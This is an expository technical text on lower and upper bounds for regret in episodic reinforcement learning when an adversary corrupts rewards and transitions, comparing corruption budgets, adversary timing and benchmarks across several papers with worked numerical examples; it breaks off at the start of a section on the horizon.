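# Lower bounds on regret in episodic reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards and transitions

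## Episodic learning, regret and how corruption is counted

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. In the episodic form, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, for example playing a game or treating a patient, and then the environment resets and a new episode begins. Most of the theory assumes that the same unknown rules determine the rewards and the transitions between states in every episode. Corruption means that something other than these rules determines the rewards or transitions in some episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from one-step problems to episodic learning. Its examples are click fraud in online advertising, patients who do not follow their prescriptions, and attacks on game-playing agents. To cover all such causes,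 theorists attribute the corruption to an adversary who watches the learner and can interfere only a limited amount.

A learner facing corruption loses reward because it has to explore, as it would in an uncorrupted environment, and because it acts on false evidence. Analysing a particular algorithm gives an upper bound on this loss, while a lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid a loss of a certain size. The size of the unavoidable loss depends on what the adversary may do, how its budget is counted, and what the learner is compared with. Papers differ on all three, though they often use the same letter C for the budget.

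### A process with three states

The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps per episode. At each step the learner takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state drawn from a distribution p(· | s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action, and perhaps on the step number, but not on how the learner got there. The problem is tabular when S and A are finite and the learner must learn about each state-action pair separately.

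A simple example has three states, called start, good and bad. Each episode has H = 5 steps and begins in the start state, where the reward is 0 and the learner goes left or right. Left leads to the good state with probability 3/4 and to the bad state with probability 1/4, and right reverses these probabilities. The good and bad states are absorbing, meaning that the learner stays there until the episode ends. The reward at each of the four remaining steps is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

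A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state and step. Its value is the expected total reward over an episode. We can compute it backwards from the last step. From step 2 on, the good state is worth 4 and the bad state 0, so going left is worth 3/4 × 4 = 3 and going right is worth 1. We can also compute the value from the occupancy measure, which is the probability under a given policy of being in each state and taking each action at each step. The value is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding reward (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*). Under "always left" the learner is in the good state with probability 3/4 at each of steps 2 to 5, which again gives 3. The occupancy measure is useful for analysing corruption because a change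 to one early transition alters the occupancy of every later step.

The learner starts without knowing any of these numbers and gets only bandit feedback, meaning that it observes the states and rewards on the path it took and nothing about other paths. If it goes left and lands in the bad state, it has one observation about going left and none about going right. Some easier models let the learner sample any state-action pair from a simulator, and others give it the rewards of all pairs after each episode.

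Regret is the total reward a comparison policy would have earned over K episodes, minus what the learner earned. Both are expected values over the chance moves within an episode. In the example, the natural comparison is "always left". A learner that chooses by coin toss in every episode loses 1 per episode on average, so its regret is K. A learner that goes right twenty times while it works out the odds, and then always goes left, has a regret of 40 however large K becomes. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than K, because the average loss per episode then approaches zero.

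### The price of learning without an adversary

A minimax lower bound states that for every algorithm there is an environment, within a stated class, in which the algorithm's expected regret reaches at least a certain size. The environment may differ from one algorithm to the next. An algorithm that always goes left has no regret in the example, but it has a regret of 2K in the twin environment where left and right swap roles, so its worst-case regret over any class that contains both is at least 2K. A lower bound therefore implies nothing about the regret in any particular easy environment. With corruption, the bound states that for every algorithm there is an environment, and an adversary who stays within the budget, such that the regret reaches the stated size. Some of these proofs let the learner know the budget in advance, which makes the result stronger.

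Ω denotes a lower bound and O an upper bound, and both hide constant factors. Õ also hides logarithmic factors. If the lower and upper bounds have the same form, the rate is known up to the hidden factors.

Without corruption, the regret rate is of order H√(SAK) when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the transition rule is the same at every step. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gave a full proof of this lower bound, which others had used based on an analogy. Its environments resemble the example, except that every action leads to the good state with probability 1/2, apart from one action in one place, which does so with probability 1/2 + ε for a small ε.

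A rough calculation gives the size of the bound. Telling a coin with success probability 1/2 + ε from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. With N candidate places for the better action, the learner needs about N/ε² episodes to find it, and until then it loses about εH in every episode. If ε is √(N/K), K episodes are barely enough, and the total loss is of order K × √(N/K) × H = H√(NK). In a tabular problem N is about S × A, which gives H√(SAK).

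Adding a waiting state before the start state extends the construction to four states. The learner decides when to leave the waiting state, and the better action works only at one particular step. The learner must now find the right step as well as the right action, so N grows by a factor of H and the bound becomes √(H³SAK). This is the rate for transitions that may differ from step to step. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) quotes the rate for such processes as H√(SAK), which is equivalent because the paper counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. When every state can occur at every step, this makes its S larger by a factor of H.

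By this standard the three-state example, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, is easy. A few dozen uncorrupted episodes are enough to tell which action is better, so any large regret is caused by the adversary.

### What the adversary may change

Suppose the adversary wants the learner to go right. It can change a reward, for instance by setting the good state's reward to zero in some episodes. It can also change a next-state distribution, so that in the corrupted episodes left leads to the good state with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4. With this second kind of corruption, the learner correctly records that it went left and ended up in the bad state, but it misjudges how likely that outcome usually is.

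The adversary may also leave the environment unchanged and falsify what the learner observes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* formalises this for rewards, motivated by sensory errors and software bugs. If a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1 in the bad state, both actions appear to be worth 4, so the learner has no reason to prefer left, although left is truly worth 3 and right 1. For rewards, whether a change is real or only reported matters only for how regret is counted. If regret is measured in the uncorrupted environment, the uncorrupted reward counts in both cases, and the corrupted one is only misleading evidence.

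If a false report leads the learner to believe it is in the good state when it is in the bad one, it will choose its next actions for the wrong state and attribute what follows to that state. The process is then no longer Markov in the states the learner observes. The corruption models that follow avoid this complication because an adversary that corrupts a transition actually moves the learner to the new state, and the learner observes that state correctly.

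### Counting corruption

The simplest budget is the number of corrupted episodes, which Lykouris and colleagues call C. In each corrupted episode the adversary may replace the entire process with another one, and in the rest it may change nothing. The learner does not know C or which episodes are affected. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, define C in the same way but tell the learner its value in advance. They state the tabular lower bound in terms of this C, with a corruption term of order S × A × C.

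A head count treats a slight nudge and a total replacement alike. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure size, and they do so separately for rewards and transitions. Write r_k and p_k for the rewards and transitions in episode k. The charges for that episode are

c_r(k) = Σ_h max over (s, a) of |r_k(s, a, h) − r(s, a)|

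c_p(k) = Σ_h max over (s, a) of Σ_s′ |p_k(s′ | s, a, h) − p(s′ | s, a)|

and the budgets C_r and C_p are the sums of these charges over all episodes. The inner sum in the second line is the L1 distance between two distributions. Because each step contributes the largest deviation at any state-action pair, the adversary pays for a change whether or not the learner comes across it. It also pays no more for changing every pair by some amount than for changing a single pair by that amount.

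The total variation distance is half the L1 distance and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the remaining reward lies between 0 and H, changing the transition probabilities by a total variation distance of v shifts its expected value by at most H × v. Analyses usually use this inequality to relate corrupted probabilities to lost reward.

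Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, measure corruption by relative changes in transition probabilities instead. When the learner has taken action a in state s, the corruption is the largest value of |p_k(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a) − 1| over the next states s′ that can occur. At each of the H steps, the sum of these values over the episodes must not exceed C_step, so the total corruption can reach H × C_step. The adversary may not make an impossible transition possible, so it cannot alter a transition that is certain in the clean process.

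*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses another unit. It scales rewards to at most 1/H per step and measures corruption as H times the largest one-step error it causes in computing a value between 0 and 1. When only the transitions are corrupted, this is H times the total variation distance.

The attack on the example lowers the chance of success after going left from 3/4 to 1/4, and its measured size depends on the unit. The probabilities of the good and bad states change from (3/4, 1/4) to (1/4, 3/4). Each changes by 1/2, so the L1 distance is 1 and the total variation is 1/2. The ratio charge is 3 − 1 = 2, because the bad state's probability triples. For the good state the charge would be only 2/3.

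| Unit | Price of the attack in one episode |
|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes (C) | 1 |
| L1 distance (C_p) | 1 |
| Total variation | 1/2 |
| Probability ratio (C_step, at that step) | 2 |
| H × total variation, as in Wei and colleagues, with H = 5 | 5/2 |

All five figures describe an attack that takes 2 off the value of going left, from 3 down to 1.

No fixed factor converts between L1 and ratio units. Each L1 term equals the clean probability of a next state times the ratio charge for that state, so the L1 distance never exceeds the ratio charge and can be much smaller. If the adversary raises the probability of an accident from 1/100 to 2/100, the L1 distance is 0.02 and the ratio charge is 1, fifty times as much. Attacks on rare events therefore add little to C_p but much more to C_step.

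The number of corrupted episodes and the sums of deviations are related only by inequalities. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, one fully corrupted episode can add up to H to C_r. It can add up to 2H to C_p, because the L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2. The bound on C_r depends on the per-step reward limit. Chen and colleagues require only that the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and H, so a single step may have reward H, and the sum of the worst-case deviations over the steps of an episode can exceed H.

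Substituting 2HC for C_p turns an upper bound in terms of C_p into one in terms of C. A lower bound in terms of C can be converted to one in terms of C_p by substituting C_p/(2H) for C, up to rounding, because an adversary with budget C_p can fully corrupt at least that many episodes. Both substitutions are valid, but either may be too pessimistic by a factor of about H. In the example, 2H is 10, while the attack uses a budget of 1.

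A bound in C does not convert into a useful bound in C_p. An adversary who shifts one transition by 0.01 in each of 10,000 episodes adds only 100 to C_p but corrupts every episode. A regret bound that grows with C is then useless, because it exceeds the most the learner could lose.

### When the adversary acts

A weak adversary fixes its corruption before it sees the learner's action. A strong adversary sees the action first and uses its corruption budget only on actions the learner takes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions (2026)* uses these terms for linear bandits, one-step problems in which rewards are linear in the features of an action. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for MDPs, calling the weak adversary "non-cheated" and the strong one "cheated".

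The timing matters because it determines how much of the budget is wasted. Suppose the example has ten actions instead of two, with left still the only good one, and the learner tries them at random. A weak adversary must disguise left in every episode, which adds 1 to C_p each time. A budget of 20 therefore lasts for 20 episodes, in which the learner goes left about twice. A strong adversary waits until the learner goes left, so the same budget disguises the first 20 attempts at left, spread over about 200 episodes. Each wrong action reduces the learner's expected reward by 2. By the time the budget runs out, the learner has lost about 36 against the weak adversary and about 360 against the strong one.

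This protection depends on the learner's randomness. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary sees the randomised policy the learner has committed to, but not the actions drawn from it. If the policy is deterministic, an adversary that knows it also knows the action in each state.

The effect of the adversary's timing also depends on how the budget counts corruption. Suppose the budget counted only corruption at state-action pairs the learner visits. In the example, a weak adversary could then apply the disguise to left in advance in every episode and use up budget only when the learner went left, which would make it as powerful as a strong adversary. A weak adversary is at a disadvantage only under a budget that also counts corruption the learner never meets, such as C_r, C_p or a count of corrupted episodes.

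Chen and colleagues obtain upper bounds on regret of order √K + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r) against a weak adversary and √K + (C_p + C_r)² against a strong one, leaving out S, A and H. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the corruption term is C_r in the weak case and C_r² in the strong one. These bounds are for two particular algorithms, so the gap between them does not prove that a strong adversary must cause that much more regret.

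### Two benchmarks

Write M for the uncorrupted process, M_k for the process that the adversary actually set in episode k, π_k for the learner's policy in that episode, and V(π, M) for the value of policy π in process M. Regret on the clean benchmark is

Σ_k [max over π of V(π, M) − V(π_k, M)]

and regret on the corrupted benchmark is

max over π of Σ_k V(π, M_k) − Σ_k V(π_k, M_k).

The clean benchmark suits a learner that wants to do well in the true environment and treats corrupted data as misinformation. It does not count what the learner earned in the corrupted episodes. The corrupted benchmark measures how much better the learner could have done by following one fixed policy through all the episodes as they occurred, including the altered ones.

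Suppose the adversary reverses the odds in the two-action example in 100 of 1,000 episodes. A learner that always goes left has no regret on the clean benchmark. It has none on the corrupted benchmark either, since left earns 900 × 3 + 100 × 1 = 2,800 over the actual sequence and right earns only 1,200. A learner that correctly guesses which 100 episodes are corrupted, and goes right only in those, earns 3,000, so its regret on the corrupted benchmark is −200. Its regret on the clean benchmark is +200, because it chose the worse action 100 times.

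Regret on the clean benchmark and regret on the corrupted benchmark differ by at most 2CH, because only the C corrupted episodes count differently, and in each of them the comparison policy's value and the learner's value can each shift by at most H. A lower bound whose corruption term is much larger than CH therefore holds on both benchmarks, up to constants. When the corruption term is of order CH or less, the bound can depend on the benchmark. Corrupted rewards are the clearest case. In Schlisselberg and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the best regret on the clean benchmark is of order √K + C_r + C_p, ignoring factors of S, A and H, while √K + C_p suffices on the corrupted benchmark, with no term for corrupted rewards.

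Lykouris and colleagues start with a third, harsher standard that compares the learner in every episode with the best policy for that episode. By this standard, the learner that always goes left has a regret of 200. They then bound this regret by the clean regret plus CH, and work with the clean regret from there on. The extra CH is unavoidable under their standard. Suppose each episode consists of H separate one-step problems, and in each of the first C episodes the adversary gives a reward of 1 to the action the learner is least likely to take at each step and 0 to the others. The learner takes the rewarded action with probability at most 1/A, so it loses at least 1 − 1/A per step. This argument does not apply to the clean benchmark, which does not count the rewards of those episodes.

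Changing transitions also complicate the choice of comparison policy. In a fixed MDP, some Markov policy, which looks only at the current state and step, does as well as any policy with memory. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit Wang and co-authors with observing that this fails when transitions vary from episode to episode. The early part of an episode may reveal which MDP the adversary has chosen, and only a policy that remembers the path can use this information. Regret against policies with memory is therefore a more demanding measure than regret against Markov policies.

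### Which result makes which choice

| Result | What the adversary may corrupt, and when | Budget | Benchmark | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Rewards and transitions, after seeing the randomised policy but not its draw (weak) | Number of episodes, unknown to the learner | Each episode's best policy, then clean regret plus CH | 0 to 1 per step |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole episodes | Number of episodes, known to the learner | Clean | About 1 per episode, as the bound implies |
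| Chen and colleagues | Rewards and transitions; weak for one algorithm, strong for the other | C_r and C_p | Clean | 0 to H per episode |
| Wei and colleagues | Rewards and transitions, on the basis of past episodes only (weak) | H × largest one-step error, summed over episodes | Clean | 0 to 1/H per step |
| Ye and colleagues | Transitions only, after the learner's action (strong) | C_step, in probability ratios at visited pairs | Clean | 0 to 1 per episode |
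| Li and Tsuchiya | Losses only, before each episode's random draws (weak) | None: any losses at all | Corrupted | Losses of 0 to 1 per step |

No two rows agree in every column, so the results cannot be ranked by their formulas alone. A difference in reward scale is enough to make two results appear to contradict each other. The upper bound of Wu and colleagues is (√(SAK) + S²A + CSA) times a power of log H. For long horizons and many episodes this lies below the uncorrupted lower bound H√(SAK), which is impossible if both use the same scale. Their rewards must therefore add up to about 1 per episode instead of H. Restating their result for rewards of up to 1 per step multiplies the whole expression by H, so the corruption term CSA becomes HCSA. Converting from episodes to C_p at the worst-case rate of 2H per episode then removes this factor of H. A horizon factor in one of these bounds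 may reflect a real difficulty of long episodes or only a choice of units, and the constructions in later sections have to separate the two.

The papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. T is the number of episodes in most of them, but Lykouris and colleagues use it for the total number of steps, K × H, so their √(SAT) is √(HSAK). Chen and colleagues use C^r for the total reward corruption. Wei and colleagues use it for reward and transition corruption together and define it as √(K Σ_k c_k²), where c_k is the charge for episode k. If the adversary puts a charge of 1 on each of 100 episodes out of 10,000, the charges sum to 100, but Wei and colleagues' C^r is 1,000.

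## The tabular lower bound: regret of order S × A × C

In this section, C is the number of episodes the adversary can corrupt, the learner knows C, and regret is measured on the clean benchmark. A lower bound of order S × A × C follows from one attack. Only one of the S × A state-action pairs is worth choosing, and a strong adversary makes it look worthless each time the learner tries it, until the C corruptions run out. The learner does not know which pair this is, so it has to try each one more than C times before ruling it out, and almost all of those tries earn nothing.

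### One state

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and one step per episode. In each episode the learner picks one of A actions and receives its reward. There are A possible worlds, and in world i, action i always gives reward 1 and every other action gives 0. The rewards have no noise, so without corruption the learner recognises the good action the first time it tries it.

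In world i, each of the first C times the learner picks action i, the adversary then changes the observed reward from 1 to 0. The learner therefore observes only zeros until it picks action i for the (C + 1)th time. Before then, it chooses exactly as it would if every action had reward 0.

Suppose first that the learner's choices involve no chance, so that while it sees only zeros it works through a fixed sequence of actions. Take any two actions i and j. One of them, say i, reaches C + 1 tries first. In world j, where j is the good action, all those tries of i come before the learner has found anything, and each costs 1. Every pair of actions therefore costs the learner at least C + 1 in one of the two worlds. There are A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so the regrets in the A worlds add up to at least A(A − 1)(C + 1)/2, and the average over the worlds is at least

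(A − 1)(C + 1)/2.

Some world has regret at least as large as the average over worlds. If the learner randomizes, the same argument holds for every outcome of its random choices, and therefore on average over them.

The count assumes that the learner tries the actions often enough, but it could give up on some of them sooner. If it never tries action j more than C times, it never discovers in world j that j is good, and its regret there is at least K − C. As long as K is at least A(C + 1), neglecting actions in this way cannot bring the average below the value above.

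The bound is exact for these worlds. A learner that tries action 1 up to C + 1 times, then action 2, and so on until one gives a reward, has regret (i − 1)(C + 1) in world i, which averages to (A − 1)(C + 1)/2 over the worlds. Even a learner that knows C and the adversary's plan cannot do better on average.

Lecture slides by Zhang (2021), *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP*, explain the bandit version of this bound by noting that an algorithm that tries every action at least C times has regret of order CA, while one that tries some action less often risks regret of order K. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove the same rate for bandits whose attacker sees the action before altering the reward. For linear bandits, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong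 Corruptions* credits Bogunovic and co-authors with a lower bound of order dC that uses only d orthogonal actions. The reward of one orthogonal action gives no information about the others, so this is a bandit with d unrelated actions.

### From one state to S states

Adding states does not by itself produce the factor S. Suppose each episode starts in one of S states chosen at random, and only one state-action pair gives a reward. Episodes that start in the other states add no regret because no reward is available there, so the learner incurs regret only while it searches among the A actions of one state. If instead every state has its own good action, the adversary has to split its budget over the S states, at C/S each. In both cases, the corruption adds about AC/2 to the total regret.

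For the lower bound to grow with the number of states, the learner must be able to choose which state it visits, so that visiting one means not visiting another. A tree of states has this property. The episode begins at the root, and each action leads with certainty to a different child state until the learner reaches a leaf, where it takes one last action. Exactly one combination of leaf and last action gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0.

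Each episode now tests one leaf-action pair, as an episode of the bandit tests one action. In a full tree with A branches at every node, more than a fraction 1 − 1/A of the states are leaves, which is at least half. The number of candidates N is therefore at least SA/2, and the bandit argument gives an average regret of at least (N − 1)(C + 1)/2, which is of order SAC. Reaching a leaf takes only about log S / log A steps, so short episodes are enough.

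Wu and colleagues state that for any algorithm there is an episodic MDP in which the regret is at least of order CSA, provided that K ≥ 2CSA. The condition on K is needed because the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so regret cannot exceed K. With fewer episodes, an adversary can still force regret of order K by using only about K/(2SA) of its budget.

The lower bound for learning without an adversary applies as well, because an adversary may always leave its budget unspent. With total rewards of at most 1 per episode, that bound is of order √(SAK). Whichever of the two is larger is at least half their sum, so the combined lower bound is of order

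√(SAK) + CSA.

The two terms are equal when C = √(K/(SA)). With SA = 100 and a million episodes, that is C = 100, and both terms are 10,000. Corrupting one episode in 10,000 is then enough to cause as much regret as all the ordinary noise.

In the tree, the adversary changes at most one reward per episode. It could instead change one transition. If the good action leads to a state with reward 1 and the others lead to a state with reward 0, the adversary can hide the good action by sending the learner to the state with reward 0 whenever the learner picks it. Ye and colleagues hide actions this way in their lower bound. A strong adversary can therefore produce the factor SA by corrupting either rewards or transitions.

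The adversary in Wu and colleagues' model can do more than this. In Zhang's account, it decides after every action whether to interfere, and it can falsify both the reward and the next state that the learner observes while the true process continues. The tree construction does not require falsified state observations, so the lower bound also holds in models where the learner always observes its state correctly.

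### An example with numbers

In one example, ten actions lead from the start state to ten rooms, and each room has ten actions, so S = 11, A = 10 and there are N = 100 candidates. With K = 20,000 episodes and C = 50, the adversary corrupts at most one episode in 400. The condition K ≥ 2CSA holds, since 2CSA = 11,000.

The table compares three plans for a learner that stops searching as soon as a pair gives a reward of 1. Each figure is an average over the 100 worlds, and the adversary only hides the good pair.

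| Learner's plan | Regret without corruption | Regret with 50 corrupted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go round all the pairs, one try each, until one pays | 49.5 | 4,999.5 |
| Try one pair 51 times before moving on to the next | 2,524.5 | 2,524.5 |
| Go round all the pairs 20 times, then repeat one of them for good | 49.5 | 19,800 |

The second plan achieves the smallest possible average regret against the hiding adversary, which is (N − 1)(C + 1)/2 = 99 × 51/2 = 2,524.5. Each additional corrupted episode raises this lower bound by 49.5, half the number of other candidates. But the second plan has the same average regret when nobody attacks. The first plan has far less regret than the second without corruption, but about twice as much with it.

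The third plan stops exploring too early. After 20 rounds it has observed 2,000 zeros, as it would have in any of the 100 worlds. Whichever pair it then commits to is wrong in 99 of them, and in each of those 99 it loses 19,980 of the 20,000 in reward it could have collected.

### The same quantity from above

The lower bound of order CSA cannot be raised much, because Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Corruption Robust Monotonic Value Propagation (CR-MVP), loses about the same amount. Like other optimistic methods, CR-MVP estimates the reward and what will follow for each state-action pair, adds a bonus for its uncertainty, and follows the policy with the highest total. If the bonuses are large enough, the total for the best policy is never below its true value. The learner's loss in an episode is then at most the amount by which it overestimated the policy it chose, and the bonuses along its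 path control that amount.

Without corruption, the bonus has to account only for noise, and it shrinks like 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of visits to the pair. If at most C of the N(s, a) observations are false, and each can be wrong by at most 1, corruption can shift their average by at most C/N(s, a). With C = 50, all of the first 50 observations could be false, but after 500 visits corruption can shift the average by at most 0.1. CR-MVP therefore adds a second bonus of order C/N(s, a). Zhang states the same fact in terms of counts, showing that the recorded number of visits to a pair, and of moves from that pair to a particular next state, each differ from the true number by at most C.

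Summing the second bonus over time gives the corruption term. A pair that the learner visits n times, with n at least C, contributes at most 1 on each of the first C visits, because a value cannot be wrong by more than the whole reward. After that it contributes C/(C + 1) + C/(C + 2) + … + C/n, which is at most C ln(n/C). The total for the pair is at most

C × (1 + ln(n/C)).

With C = 50 and n = 5,000 this is about 280. Summing over all SA state-action pairs gives CSA times a logarithm. The noise bonuses for one pair, 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, sum to at most 2√n. If SA pairs share K visits, the total is largest when each pair gets the same number, and is then at most 2√(SAK). The two bonuses thus produce the two terms of the lower bound.

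Up to logarithmic factors, the full regret bound for CR-MVP is √(SAK) + S²A + CSA. The S²A term does not grow with K or C. It is at most √(SAK) when K ≥ S³A, and at most CSA when C ≥ S. In either case, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

Lykouris and colleagues used the same technique in an appendix to their earlier paper, adding a bonus of order C × H²/N(s, a) to UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm. They obtained a corruption term of order CSA times a logarithm, with additional factors of H. CR-MVP mainly improves the dependence on the horizon, which enters its bound only through a logarithm.

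That comparison depends on the definition of C. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues refer to the number of corrupted episodes, while Zhang's slides define C as the number of corrupted time steps. The lower bound is the same under both definitions because the adversary in the tree corrupts one step per episode. The definition can matter for the upper bound, because C corrupted episodes may contain CH corrupted steps if the adversary corrupts all H steps of each episode.

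### Why the factor SA depends on the adversary's timing

The attack works because the adversary uses its corruption budget only when the learner tries the good pair. A weak adversary, as in the earlier example with ten actions, wastes most of its budget on episodes in which a randomising learner tries a different pair.

Suppose that in the example with 100 candidates the learner picks a pair uniformly at random in each episode until one gives a reward. A strong adversary with a budget of 50 can prolong the search to 5,100 episodes on average, which gives an average regret of 5,049. A weak adversary that disguises the good pair in the same way uses up its budget after 50 episodes. The learner's average regret is then 49.5 during the attack and 99 in the search afterwards, for a total of 148.5.

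Against a weak adversary, the hiding argument therefore gives a bound of only order C, with no factor of S or A. The adversary sets the reward of every state-action pair to 0 in the first C episodes, so the learner learns nothing in that time and its regret is close to 1 per episode.

For bandits this smaller bound is the right one. The reason is that a weak adversary's corrupted rewards are just another sequence of rewards, fixed in each episode before the learner draws its action. Algorithms for adversarial bandits are built for arbitrary sequences of this kind. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, recall that the first such algorithm already achieved regret of order √(AK log A), and they point out that the basic adversarial setting covers attackers who act before the learner does. That regret is on the corrupted benchmark. The clean one differs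 from it by at most 2CH, which is 2C here, so on the clean benchmark the result is

√(AK log A) + 2C,

with no factor of A on the corruption term, and the algorithm does not need to know C. Wang and colleagues accordingly separate the two cases: the unavoidable cost of corruption in a bandit is of order AC when the attacker sees the action and of order C when it does not.

Removing the factor of A from algorithms designed for mostly uncorrupted bandits took some time. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2019) obtained a corruption term of order AC against a weak adversary without knowing C, which matches the lower bound for a strong adversary.

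The reduction to adversarial bandits fails against a strong adversary because of how adversarial bandit algorithms estimate rewards. They draw actions at random and divide each observed reward by the probability of the action, which keeps the estimates of rarely tried actions fair on average. If an action has probability 1/100, each observed reward for it is multiplied by 100. A weak adversary gains nothing from this, because it corrupts the action in every episode and the learner draws it in only one of a hundred. As *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains, a strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the action, and then each unit of its budget shifts the estimate by 100.

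A learner that does not randomise loses its advantage over a weak adversary. Transitions in the tree are certain, so a weak adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can predict which pair the learner will test next, and can disguise the good pair in exactly the episodes that test it. Every deterministic algorithm therefore faces the lower bound of order SAC even when the adversary moves first. Optimistic algorithms normally choose the policy with the highest estimate and use no randomness, so a finer analysis cannot remove the factor SA for them.

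For MDPs with corrupted transitions, the role of S and A against a weak adversary is less clear. The reduction that works for bandits needs an algorithm with low regret however the environment changes, and no such algorithm exists if transitions may change arbitrarily. The known upper bounds come from the optimistic approach. Wei and colleagues build their method from algorithms that each assume a particular level of corruption θ, and for tabular problems their example of such an algorithm has regret of order

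√(SAK) + S²A + SAθ,

with additional factors of H and logarithms. The corruption term contains SA, whereas the hiding argument gives a weak adversary only order C. The two results leave a gap of SA between them, and a randomised method might close some of it.

The upper bound of Wei and colleagues is for an adversary that sees only past episodes, and the lower bound of Wu and colleagues is for one that sees the current action, so the factor SA in the lower bound does not apply to the setting of Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues describe their regret of √K + C as matching that lower bound, and Schlisselberg and colleagues repeat this in their summary of the field. Both leave out S, A and H. The statement is correct at that level of detail, since regret must grow in proportion to C against either adversary, but it can give the impression that this gap does not exist.

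### When the learner does not know the budget

CR-MVP needs to know C to set its bonus. A strong adversary can exploit a learner that has to guess C, because an algorithm that performs well without corruption rarely tries actions that look bad.

Suppose there are N options, one of which always gives reward 1/2 while the rest give 0, and an algorithm has expected regret R without corruption. Each try of a bad option adds 1/2 to the regret, so the algorithm tries bad options at most 2R times on average. There are N − 1 bad options, so it tries at least one of them, b, at most 2R/(N − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, it tries b at most 4R/(N − 1) times with probability at least 1/2.

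In a second world, b pays 1, but the adversary changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner tries b, up to a budget of 4R/(N − 1). Until the budget runs out, the learner sees what it would see in the first world, so it behaves the same way. With probability at least 1/2, the budget lasts through all K episodes, and the learner then loses at least 1/2 in every episode in which it does not try b. Its expected regret is therefore at least (K − 4R/(N − 1))/4, which is close to K/4.

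With N = 100, K = 1,000,000 and R = √(NK) = 10,000, a budget of about C = 404 corrupted episodes is enough to make the learner lose roughly 250,000. A learner that knew the budget would have lost on the order of √(NK) + CN, about 50,000 before constants and logarithms.

This limits what any guarantee for an unknown budget can look like. Suppose that an algorithm has regret of order √K + C^α K^β for every C and K, and leave out the number of options. Without corruption its regret is of order √K, so an adversary with C of order √K can force regret of order K. For the guarantee to be true, C^α K^β must then be at least of order K. Substituting √K for C gives K^(α/2 + β), so the condition is

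α/2 + β ≥ 1.

A bound of √K + C has α = 1 and β = 0 and violates the condition, although it is achievable when the learner knows C. Bounds of √K + C² and √K + C√K both satisfy it with equality.

In slides, Zhang attributes this result to Wu and colleagues but gives the condition as α + β/2 ≥ 1, with the exponents swapped. That version cannot be right, because it would rule out α = 0 and β = 1, which every algorithm achieves trivially since its regret is at most K. Wang and colleagues' result agrees with the derivation. If the regret is of order K^a + C^b, then b must be at least 1/a, so a clean regret of √K requires a corruption term of at least C².

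Among bounds of this form, Chen and colleagues' bound of √K + (C_p + C_r)² against a strong adversary therefore has the best possible exponent on the corruption term when the learner does not know the budget. That lack of knowledge is why the term is quadratic, rather than linear as in CR-MVP.

Other versions of the argument cover different settings. Yang and colleagues show that if an algorithm has regret of order √K on every two-action bandit, an attacker with a budget of order K^(1/2 + 2ε) can raise its regret to order K^(1 − ε) with high probability, for any ε between 0 and 1/8. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves that if a seller who learns from buyers' responses has regret R without corruption, a corruption budget of 2R is enough to make the regret linear in the number of rounds.

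A learner can tolerate a small amount of corruption without knowing C. Lykouris and colleagues observe that their modified version of UCBVI withstands any C below √(T/(SA)), where T is the total number of steps, and still has the best known regret when there is no corruption. This is because a bonus set for C = √(K/(SA)) adds about SA × √(K/(SA)) = √(SAK) to the regret, which the learner would incur from noise anyway. Ignoring constants, logarithms and H, the attack above starts to work at the same level of corruption, because 4R/(N − 1) is about 4√(K/N) when R is √(NK). In the last numerical example, an algorithm tuned this way withstands about 100 corrupted episodes, and about 400 can ruin it.

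The weak adversary again causes much less damage, because it would have to corrupt all K episodes to hide option b from a learner that tries it at random times. This is why Wei and colleagues can achieve regret of order √K + C without knowing C. Their algorithm keeps several base algorithms, each with a different guess at C, and picks one at random to run in each episode.

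## How the horizon enlarges the cost of a corrupted transition

The total reward of an episode in the tree is at most 1, so the adversary causes the same regret whether it changes the reward of the good pair or the state it leads to. When the learner can earn a reward at every step, a changed transition can do more harm than a changed reward, because it can leave the learner in a worse state for the rest of the episode, while a changed reward affects only one step. The horizon H can also increase the regret when the best action differs from step to step, because the learner then has up to H separate choices to get right and the adversary can obscure each of them.

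### What one transition is worth

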